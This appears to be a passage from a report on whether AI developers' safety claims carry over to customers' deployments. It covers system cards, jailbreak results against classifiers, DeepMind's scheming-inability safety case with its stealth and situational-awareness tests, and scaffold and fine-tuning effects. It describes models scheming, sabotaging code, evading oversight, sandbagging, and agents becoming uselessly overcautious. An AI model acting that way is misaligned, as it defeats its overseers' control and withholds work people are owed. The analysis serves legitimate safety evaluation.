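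The objection is much weaker against inability claims. If a model cannot write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), it doesn't matter why someone wants one. Anthropic gave several models known crashes in a test version of part of the Firefox browser and asked them to develop exploits. Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Both used the same scaffold on the same task, so the difference must come largely from the models.

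Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument has exceptions. They write mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the reply to their essay, is about where to put protective measures, but a developer could extend its reasoning to limits on capability. The developer could then claim that a model cannot complete a certain task in any deployment that uses the original weights and a scaffold within the tested margin. Such a claim can be true of thousands of deployments without anyone examining each one.

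The claim has to be narrow, however. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still help an attacker. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not replace most of the world-class expertise needed to develop a new biological weapon, but that it could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts. A customer who remembered only the first half of that conclusion would underestimate the risk. Developers can also claim fewer limits as their models improve, which strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences outside the model.

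### One set of weights released in two forms

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that restrict work in cybersecurity, biology and some other areas. Claude Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. For each test, Anthropic chose whether to examine the model with or without the safeguards, so the results show which claims apply to both products.

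The conclusions about dangerous capabilities come mostly from testing the model without safeguards, and they apply to both products. One is that the model falls below Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic described as a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, two of three teams of general biologists with access to the model outperformed all three teams of specialists. Some of the other tests used an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness training removed. Anthropic expected that version's relevant abilities to be broadly similar to the finished model's but did not compare them directly. Even a claim about the weights may therefore rely on an untested assumption that results from one version apply to another.

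Anthropic makes a separate argument for cybersecurity, where it reports no capability results for Fable 5. It argues that the classifiers detect hacking tasks, that most interfaces then pass the request to Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 therefore gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. In one set of tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The conclusion depends on a claim about an older model and on users being unable to get past the classifiers.

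The evidence for that condition is mixed:

- An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.
- In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task and none that worked generally.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, though it could not reliably complete long tasks.

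Evidence about a safeguard can be as hard to transfer as evidence about a model. Participants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, instead of Fable 5. Part of the safeguard system reads a model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train that part separately for each model and acknowledges that the two versions are not identical.

Customers also receive different safeguards. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8. In the programming interface, it fails unless the customer has arranged an alternative. Either outcome may prevent misuse, but an agent that stops halfway through a task creates a different hazard from one that continues with a weaker model. On general tests of harmful requests, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.9% of the time through the programming interface without a system prompt (standing instructions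 from the operator) and 98.5% of the time in the claude.ai chat product. In longer conversations about child safety, it responded appropriately 88% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time in claude.ai. A customer who builds on the interface without a system prompt therefore cannot rely on the claude.ai figures.

Anthropic calls the results for Fable 5 a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the published assessment because it had changed how one safeguard worked.

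The alignment assessment is mostly shared, since Anthropic ran it on the model without the added safeguards. But Fable 5 behaves like a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and in a smaller set of tests designed to provoke misuse, more than half of the conversations passed to Opus 4.8 at some point. Because the release was general, Anthropic also had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments, and it acknowledges that it can monitor outside organisations much less closely than its own staff. It therefore reused its evidence about the model's behaviour but had to write new arguments about what that behaviour could lead to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again covers one model in two forms.

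### A model retrained for one product

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, involves a different kind of reuse because each version runs on a model with additional training. OpenAI (2025) described the first version in an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card. It ran on an o3 model trained further on programming, and each agent worked in its own cloud container without internet access.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) introduced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding. People could use it in the cloud or from the terminal or editor on their own computers. An argument that relied on the first product's sealed container would not cover an agent on a programmer's laptop unless the laptop had an equivalent safeguard.

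Later documents separate the two kinds of protection clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) has one section on measures in the product, such as the sandbox that confines the agent and the limits on its network access. Another section covers measures in the model, such as training it to refuse harmful tasks. A customer who put the same model into a different product could reuse the section on the model, but would have to replace the product measures.

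A claim about a model may also no longer hold after additional training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex has significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities. Any claim that GPT-5.2 was too weak to carry out some kind of cyberattack would therefore need new tests before it could apply to GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), a separate card for the coding model, carries over the company's approach to biology. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex, like its other recent models, as having "High" capability in biology, a level that calls for extra safeguards, and gives it the same biological safeguards as the rest of the GPT-5 family. This kind of reuse is fairly safe because an unnecessary safeguard is much less harmful than a missing one. OpenAI would need evidence to carry over a claim that the model was *not* capable of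 something. This was also the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution.

OpenAI did repeat its tests of prohibited content, and the new model performed about as well in conversation as GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose model. That result is useful to a customer who wants a chat assistant, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that edits files and runs commands for hours.

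### How far each claim carries over

| Type of claim | What it belongs to | Who can reuse it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot complete a dangerous task, even without restraints. | The weights, together with the tested range of scaffolds and further training | Any customer within that range, including one with weak safeguards | A better scaffold, further training, or missed abilities; newer models may be too capable for the claim. |
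| Inability inferred from a stronger model | The comparison between the two models | Customers of the weaker model | The "weaker" model turns out to be better at the task in question. |
| Refusal: the model declines certain requests. | The weights and, in part, the system prompt | Customers who use the unmodified model with equivalent instructions | Jailbreaks, further training, or harmless-looking requests that serve a harmful purpose |
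| Safeguard: a classifier blocks certain uses. | The developer's serving system | Customers whose requests pass through the same classifier with the same settings | A different route to the model, a new jailbreak, or an update |
| Control: the model could not get past the measures around it. | The organisation that runs the measures | Mostly that organisation; others may reuse some test results. | Slow responses to alerts, wider permissions, stolen weights, or a model that outperforms the red team |
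| Trustworthiness: the model would not cause the harm even if it could. | The weights and the range of situations in the tests | In principle, almost any customer with the unmodified weights; current evidence supports much less. | Unfamiliar situations, rare inputs, further training, or a model that behaves well only in tests |
| Deference: an AI adviser judges the deployment safe. | The adviser and its information about the deployment | Customers can reuse evidence about the adviser but need a new verdict. | An unreliable adviser, or a change in the deployment after the verdict |

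## A trial of reusing a developer's safety case for a customer's system

In 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case as a component of a safety case for an imaginary robotics company. Google DeepMind's case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The attempt failed, even though an inability claim ought to be the easiest kind to pass from a developer to a customer, because it shouldn't depend on anyone's safeguards. The company had to build most of the argument itself.

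### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind published its case in May 2025. It did not try to show that the model had good aims. It supposed that the model might be *misaligned*, meaning that it might pursue aims its developers did not intend, and claimed that it could not cause severe harm even then. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describes an argument with two branches:

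1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

*Stealth* here is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. *Situational awareness* is the model's grasp of its own position. DeepMind divided it into knowing facts about language models and how companies oversee them, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking out new information about the current deployment. A model trying to slip a flaw into Google's software would need both to realise that an engineer was going to review its code and to write the flaw so that the engineer missed it. If it could do only one of these, it should fail.

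DeepMind supported the first branch by comparing AI systems to employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company or taking it over. If Google oversees an AI system at least as well as it oversees its staff, the system would need similar skill to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited earlier writing on how misaligned systems might behave, which it labelled expert consensus.

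The second branch rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to take a forbidden action and hide the evidence. In most of the awareness tests, it could finish a task only if it realised that it first had to change a configuration file. DeepMind concluded that the model was worse than humans at the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks. DeepMind also published the tests for others to use.

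### What the outside reviewers found

The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural wish to believe its own conclusion.

The reviewers also held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of their criticism is too strict. But a customer would be making a deployment decision, so the strict standard is the right one for reuse. The reviewers found the case unusually open about its structure and weak points compared with most public justifications for deploying a model.

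They first struggled to work out what the case covered, because they could not tell which parts of the deployed system belonged to "the AI model". So they drew up their own description of a typical internal deployment, with eleven components, including a scaffold, a memory, tools, monitors and the people who review the work. In their view, DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the language model. Some tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, but mostly in a single session. A scaffold that keeps notes between sessions might gradually supply the awareness that the model lacked in the tests, so a customer with such a scaffold could not rely on the results alone.

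The case did not define "severe harm" either. In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly, and had left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a specific threshold, so they took one from American and British sources: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

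The term "internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use within Google DeepMind, or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android and Chrome. If it meant all of Google, one sabotaged software update could reach billions of people. The safety case did not identify the teams that would use the model or the checks on their work.

The main claim was also broader than its supporting argument, covering any severe harm from a misaligned model while the argument was about scheming. The reviewers understood this to be deliberate. DeepMind assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, and this assumption mattered a great deal for reuse.

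For the first branch, the reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without unusual stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

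Both examples are imperfect because they were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that one bad change can pass through ordinary controls and cause severe harm. A saboteur who could make such a change look like an honest mistake might not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

The reviewers also doubted that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth. A user's prompt might supply information that a model with poor situational awareness couldn't work out itself, and a model with poor stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacked both abilities, so that the conclusion would hold even if only one was necessary. DeepMind had already collected evidence on both, so this would have been a modest change to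 the argument's structure, but strengthening the evidence would have been harder.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In another stealth test, models influenced people's decisions without detection in 35–56% of attempts. Barrett and colleagues later noted that the human comparison scores were noisy and that on two of the five stealth tests the comparison went the other way. DeepMind had also taken no steps to rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

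The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the tested skills, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. They based these grades on judgement rather than calculated probabilities, but the gap is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to reuse the case, because a customer needs the claim about real use.

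### RobotCorp tries to use the case

Barrett and colleagues published their trial in August 2026. They mainly wanted to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand the safety arguments they rely on, and reusing DeepMind's case was one of their scenarios. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial for twelve weeks. Some played the experts who write a safety case, and others played the managers who have to act on it. A team leader and the method's developer supported them.

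That leader, Stephen Barrett, had also led the outside review, in which the method's developer, Robin Bloomfield, took part. The trial therefore repeats many of the review's criticisms and is not a second, independent opinion on DeepMind's case. It does add an account of what happens when someone tries to use the case.

The fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to speed up software development. The company already has a safety case for code written by humans, so its safety team only has to address the new risks from the agent scheming or making mistakes. The agent must stay within the company's usual limits, which are a very low risk of injury to anyone and losses below $10 million.

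The team started with a rough plan to let the whole company use the model and checked whether DeepMind's case could support it. They found three obstacles.

DeepMind made its claim about Google's own use of the model and assumed that Google's oversight was in place. RobotCorp has its own engineers and way of reviewing code. In principle, it could have treated Google's oversight as a condition of use and shown that its own was at least as good. But DeepMind had not described Google's oversight in enough detail to compare the two.

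The claim was also too weak. On the reviewers' reading, it ruled out only losses of more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's $10 million limit. A coding error that led to a $50 million recall would be a disaster for RobotCorp without contradicting anything DeepMind had claimed. A claim that the model could not cause a $10 million loss, by contrast, would also satisfy a customer who worried only about losses above $1 billion. The reviewers assumed the $1 billion figure, but without any figure from DeepMind, RobotCorp would have had even less to work with.

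The last obstacle was the unresolved defeaters in DeepMind's argument, several of which DeepMind had listed itself. For example, an AI system might act too quickly for its overseers, or commercial pressure might lead a company to supervise it less closely than it supervises its staff. RobotCorp could not use the argument's conclusion as a settled premise while such doubts remained.

The first two obstacles are unsurprising because DeepMind did not write the case for customers. RobotCorp's attempt was like using one railway station's safety case at another station, which EN 50129 does not allow without a new argument. A developer writing for customers could describe the oversight they need and choose a lower harm threshold. But rewriting the case would not remove the third obstacle, because resolving doubts about the tests requires better tests or better reasons to trust the existing ones.

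### An inability case that depended on control

DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues argue that it was in effect a control argument, because the model's supposed inability depended on Google's oversight. In the earlier diamond example, an infant cannot steal the diamond from anywhere, while a clumsy adult cannot steal it from a guarded building but might well take it from an unlocked house. DeepMind's tests suggest that the model is like the clumsy adult. Google's oversight corresponds to the guards, and a customer who obtains the model does not get that oversight with it.

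The inability label is partly right, since the stealth tests do measure something about the model. One could rewrite the claim in a reusable, conditional form: "if oversight is at least this good, the model is not stealthy enough to get past it." But a customer would need to know how good the oversight must be and then provide it, which is most of what a control argument requires.

A true inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to companies like RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can still make one for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in their 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An argument that the model would never want to cause harm would be just as useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case. They therefore expect that customers will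 have to write their own control arguments, and they want developers to support these with explicit conditions of use.

The trial used an old model, and DeepMind's approach has since changed. Google DeepMind's *frontier safety* page lists two newer versions of its safety framework, from September 2025 and April 2026. Google DeepMind says it monitors the reasoning and actions of its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, for signs of misalignment and stops the model when necessary. If a safety case for Argon relied on this control measure, customers would need to know whether the monitoring covered their use of the model.

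### What RobotCorp did instead

Once the team saw that they could not fix DeepMind's case, they stopped developing that plan and looked for a decision they could defend. They first limited the agent to the product development team, and only for writing code. This removed many possible harms, including some that would have been very awkward to analyse, such as an agent helping RobotCorp's safety engineers build the systems meant to check it.

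The team then drew a wider boundary around the system. The new safety case covered the agent with its scaffold and permissions, the process that checks its code, the robots that run the code, and the monitoring of other company systems that the agent might affect. They treated the underlying model as a bought-in part. This gave them more places to stop an error. For example, if a bad instruction got through the code checks, a physical limit on the robot's force might still prevent an injury.

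The new main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm through its use over three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contained the agent's code. The team divided the allowance as follows:

| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance | Where the argument belongs |
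|---|---|---|
| A person acting with malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate case on misuse |
| A mistake, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | A separate case on mistakes |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | The case in the trial |

The shares add up to 1 in 10,000, but the numbers are only a sketch. Nobody explained where the total came from. The team divided harm from scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through RobotCorp's other systems, but gave the whole 1 in 40,000 to the first and left nothing for the second. Two of the three shares depend on safety cases that the team did not write.

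The argument about harm through the robots' code had three parts: DeepMind's inability argument, which the team kept for the time being as extra support; checks on the agent's code before it entered a product; and physical protections that would work even if the code was faulty. Such layers can greatly reduce the risk if suitable evidence supports them. In a hypothetical case where the checks missed one harmful change in 100 and the physical protections failed to contain one in 100 of those, only one in 10,000 would lead to injury. This calculation works only if the two layers fail independently, and a common weakness could defeat both, as happened on Ariane 5.

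The most instructive change was to the assumption about oversight. RobotCorp had at first adopted DeepMind's premise that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. The team later withdrew it because it contained no measurable quantity, so no result could count against it. They replaced it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a stated proportion of harmful changes that testers plant in the code, without raising so many false alarms that developers cannot work. The team had not yet chosen the proportion or run the test, but a poor result would now show that the argument had failed.

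This also removed four of the ten defeaters about oversight. All four were objections to the claim that a human reviewer could outmatch the agent, which the new argument no longer relied on. Sandbagging also mattered less, because the new checks are done on the code the agent writes and depend less on whether it tried its best in a test of its abilities.

RobotCorp gained more from the published doubts about DeepMind's argument than from the argument's conclusion. The team carried several of these doubts into their own analysis and designed controls around them. But 11 of the 18 defeaters in their summary table concerned the inability argument they had inherited, and they planned to delete that argument from the next version. They had noticed that it made little sense to rely on an argument they had called flawed elsewhere in the same case.

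Some of RobotCorp's problems did not arise in DeepMind's case. If RobotCorp discovered the agent was scheming, it could suspend the agent and withdraw its recent code. But robots already working in customers' factories would still contain older code, and a hidden fault might injure someone years later. RobotCorp would have to rely on the physical protections, an audit of the code it had shipped and, if necessary, a recall. The team were unsure whether an audit and recall would work on a large scale.

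The team also compared its case with British government guidance on insiders (employees who misuse their access to harm their employer). It found risks it had missed, such as an agent influencing RobotCorp's employees or helping an outsider get into the company's systems, but had no time to follow them up. The comparison suggests that even a customer who studies its own system closely can overlook important hazards, which is a reason for developers to share their analysis of how a model might cause harm.

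Finally, the team changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further work on the controls and the evidence. The decision would be made at a *gate review*, a point where managers decide whether a project should continue. A mistaken decision to stop that work could be reversed, and the case now had to show only that a later argument for deployment might succeed.

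RobotCorp therefore never claimed that the agent was safe to use. All the test results for the new code checks were still "to be gathered", and because the company was fictional, they would not be. The trial gives good reasons why this particular case could not serve as a component, but it cannot show that RobotCorp's replacement would have worked. The team also did not compare the cost of the extra controls with the time the agent would save, so the head of product development would have had to decide on the funding without knowing whether the agent was likely to be worth it.

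## Testing whether a claim holds in a new deployment

RobotCorp's team found the problems in Google DeepMind's case by reading it. If another developer's claim looked usable on paper, the customer would still need to know whether it holds once the model has the customer's own scaffold, instructions or training. The way to find out is to run the same tests in the developer's configuration and the customer's, and compare the results.

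### A transfer test in five steps

Suppose the developer of the bank's model reports that it flags 95% of the fraudulent invoices in a test set when it receives one whole invoice at a time. The bank's scaffold splits each invoice up. One call to the model checks the arithmetic, another checks the supplier's name, a third checks the account number, and a last call combines the answers. To find out whether the 95% figure carries over, the bank can take five steps:

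1. Write down the exact configuration that produced the figure, including the model version and settings such as the amount of reasoning.
2. List everything that the bank's own deployment changes.
3. Predict which claims each change could break. Splitting an invoice might hide a fraud that shows only when someone compares the supplier's name with the account number. It is much less likely to affect whether the agent writes politely to suppliers.
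4. Choose the largest acceptable difference. The bank might accept a drop of 2 percentage points, given what a missed fraud costs and how many its other checks would catch.
5. Run the same invoices through both configurations and score them in the same way.

The bank should choose the acceptable difference before it sees any results, because a manager who wants to launch the agent will be tempted to accept a 3-point drop after seeing one. It also needs to rerun the developer's configuration instead of relying on the published 95%. The developer may have used easier invoices or more lenient scoring, and the bank would then mistake the resulting difference in scores for an effect of its scaffold.

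### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose the bank tests each configuration on 100 fraudulent invoices. The developer's configuration flags 95 and the bank's flags 93. An ordinary statistical test finds no significant difference, but that doesn't show that the bank's scaffold is harmless. With so few invoices, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 7.5 percentage points in the share flagged to a rise of about 3.5.

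*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is larger than the chosen margin unless the data rule this out in both directions. The bank calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies between −2 and +2 points. An interval from −1.2 to −0.3 passes because, although the scaffold probably does some harm, the harm is too small to matter to the bank. An interval from −7.5 to +3.5 fails. If the bank only cares about drops, it can check just the lower end.

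If both configurations really flag 95% of frauds, the bank needs about 2,000 invoices in each to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard with a 2-point margin. This figure applies if the two sets of results are independent. Testing both configurations on the same invoices usually reduces it, since some invoices are easy or hard for both. A bank that can't collect that many could accept a wider margin and strengthen its other checks to compensate.

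### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, carried out a comparison of this kind on six leading models, in a paper revised in October. The models answered questions directly and through simple versions of three common scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a notepad and a text search;
- *multi-agent*, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise;
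- *map-reduce*, in which the model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers, much as the bank's scaffold does.

The questions came from four benchmarks that test whether a model relies on stereotypes, repeats common misconceptions, refuses the right requests, or agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses (*sycophancy*). Gringras registered the main hypotheses and a margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

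On average, the models answered 75.9% of questions safely when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both drops were statistically significant, but their confidence intervals lay well inside the equivalence margin, so both scaffolds passed the test. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

A customer might take this to mean that ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds are safe to use with any model. The averages hide too much for that. Here is how often five of the models resisted agreeing with the user:

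| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The overall change of 0.4 points looks like no effect because Llama 4's improvement cancels out Opus 4.6's decline. A company that deployed Opus 4.6 based on the average would get a much more sycophantic assistant than it expected. The table omits the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered these questions instead, and Gringras had to discard those 2,000 answers. A bank could make the same mistake if it recorded the model it requested without checking which one answered.

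Averaging over different kinds of question can also hide large changes in accuracy. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on stereotype questions where the text contained the answer. It raised accuracy by 4.1 points on questions about common misconceptions. When Gringras checked each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point margin.

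Gringras also found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. This is consistent with the large changes in the table, because effects in opposite directions largely cancel out in the overall figure. A customer therefore needs the result for its own model and for the behaviour it relies on.

The study also suggests that these effects are hard to predict. Gringras registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and confirmed one, that the multi-agent scaffold would make models less sycophantic. Gringras also predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on the benchmark of common misconceptions, but map-reduce lowered accuracy on it by 19.3 points. Such predictions can help a company decide what to test first, but they aren't reliable enough to justify skipping a test.

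### When the scaffold changes the question

Part of the map-reduce result comes from the way Gringras measured safety. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. When the map-reduce scaffold split up a question, the answer options almost never reached the model calls that worked on the parts, although the final call included them again. Most of the work therefore went into answering a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

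Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the models resisted sycophancy 53.3% of the time instead of 33.7%, and avoided stereotypes 99.2% of the time instead of 94.3%. Their general knowledge score fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the free-form ones, so the differences may come from the question format, the scoring, or both. Gringras warns against interpreting them as changes in the models' underlying safety.

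In a further test on 200 questions about stereotypes and misconceptions, Gringras put the answer options back into every call. Four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost under map-reduce, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options seem to explain much of the drop in some models, though the new version also changed the instructions in each call.

The bank's invoices don't come with answer options, so it may never see this particular drop. But its scaffold could still fail to pass on something the model needs, which is what caused the drop. Gringras recommends checking what reaches each call. The bank could log a few hundred calls and count how often the call that checks the account number also receives the supplier's name.

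A scaffold's name is not enough to show whether a claim holds in a new deployment. On 50 stereotype questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points, while one built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by only 4. The LangChain version included the original question in every call. The sample was small, but the gap is large enough that a developer's claim about "map-reduce scaffolds" in general is hard to rely on.

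The scoring method needs the same care. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords instead of asking a model to judge them, four of five exploratory findings would have been wrong or exaggerated. Results also depend on how unreadable answers are counted. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, and by 10.7 if they are left out. The bank should decide beforehand whether to count an agent's gibberish about a fraudulent invoice as a missed fraud.

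The study's limits affect how far others can use it. Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when that model's results are excluded. The benchmarks cover everyday faults but not dangerous capabilities or scheming. The scaffolds had no web search or other outside tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The exact numbers are therefore less useful to a customer than the evidence that effects differ so much between models.

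### Agents that look safer because they do less

Gringras scored answers, but the bank's agent also changes records. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated office. The user begins with ordinary requests to read and edit files, then asks for something dangerous, such as removing the human approval step from a rule about releasing software. The agent fails only if the file ends up unsafe, whatever the agent said about the request.

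Bisconti and colleagues then moved some of the models from a simple scaffold of the team's own to commercial or open-source ones. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 23.1% of the dangerous cases in the simple scaffold and in 3.8% when it ran through OpenAI's Codex. But in Codex the agent also rarely carried out the harmless edits, and a combined score for doing useful work while avoiding unsafe changes fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. The new scaffold had made the agent nearly useless, so its low failure rate is little evidence of good judgement.

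Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate moved slightly the other way, from 20.5% in the simple scaffold to 24.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about six more failures in 156 cases, which could easily be chance. But 156 cases are also far too few to show that the two scaffolds are equivalent within 2 points.

A transfer test for an agent needs harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. An invoice agent that pays nobody would pass a test containing only fraudulent invoices, and the bank would not notice the problem until its suppliers complained.

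### New instructions and compressed weights

Customers nearly always write their own instructions. Gringras tested the effect of wording by keeping the same four calls and changing only what the instructions asked the model to review. Strong warnings to look for bias lowered accuracy on stereotype questions in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models became too cautious, replying that they couldn't tell in 31.6% of cases where the text contained the answer, compared with 9.4% without the review. But strong warnings about misconceptions improved every model's accuracy on questions about misconceptions, with the largest gain, 18.7 points, for Llama 4.

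Gringras did not run the planned significance tests on these figures, but the direction was the same in all six models. So if the bank tells its agent to be extremely suspicious of fraud, it should also measure how many honest invoices the agent holds up.

A customer who runs its own copy of a model may also compress it. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower precision, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster. Because this changes the weights, a claim about the original model may not hold for the compressed one. Gringras tested Llama 4 only in an 8-bit version, so the results apply to that version and do not show what the compression changed. A customer who uses a different precision should include it in the list of changes and run the same items on both versions.

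### Training the model further

*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights directly. The bank might fine-tune its model on 10,000 old invoices and its staff's decisions about them. Such data contains nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on it can still weaken the model's safety training. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Qi and colleagues reported this effect in 2023.

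The choice of harmless training examples can greatly affect how often attacks on a model succeed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers selected 100 harmless examples that pushed the model's weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after the model was trained on these examples, compared with 13% after training on 100 harmless examples chosen at random. The bank would struggle to find such examples by screening its data, because ordinary filters detect harmful content and these examples contain none.

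One possible explanation comes from experiments in *DataShield* (2026), which suggest that a model fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognise a harmful request but becomes more willing to comply with requests in general. If that is right, asking the model whether a request is harmful would not reveal the damage. The bank would have to make harmful requests and see whether the model complies.

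Fine-tuning can also have much stranger effects. In *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. A model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, might start giving disturbing answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Researchers disagree about how common this is:

- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in all four of its main models after training on each of three harmful data sets. Some of these models had shown much less misalignment than others beforehand, but this did not protect them.
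- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both were very large.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) could produce it but found that it depended on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, until the researchers realised that much of this came from differences in the length of the answers.

Some of the disagreement may come from how misalignment is measured. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies copy the original test, whose results depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, across 8 open models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall scores could behave badly in different ways. Comparing a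 single misalignment score before and after fine-tuning may therefore miss a change that matters to a particular customer.

The finding of 2 in 12 is only partly reassuring, because the effect was stronger in larger models and the most capable commercial models may well be large. The same paper found that stopping training early prevented the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task, because models usually learned the task before they became misaligned.

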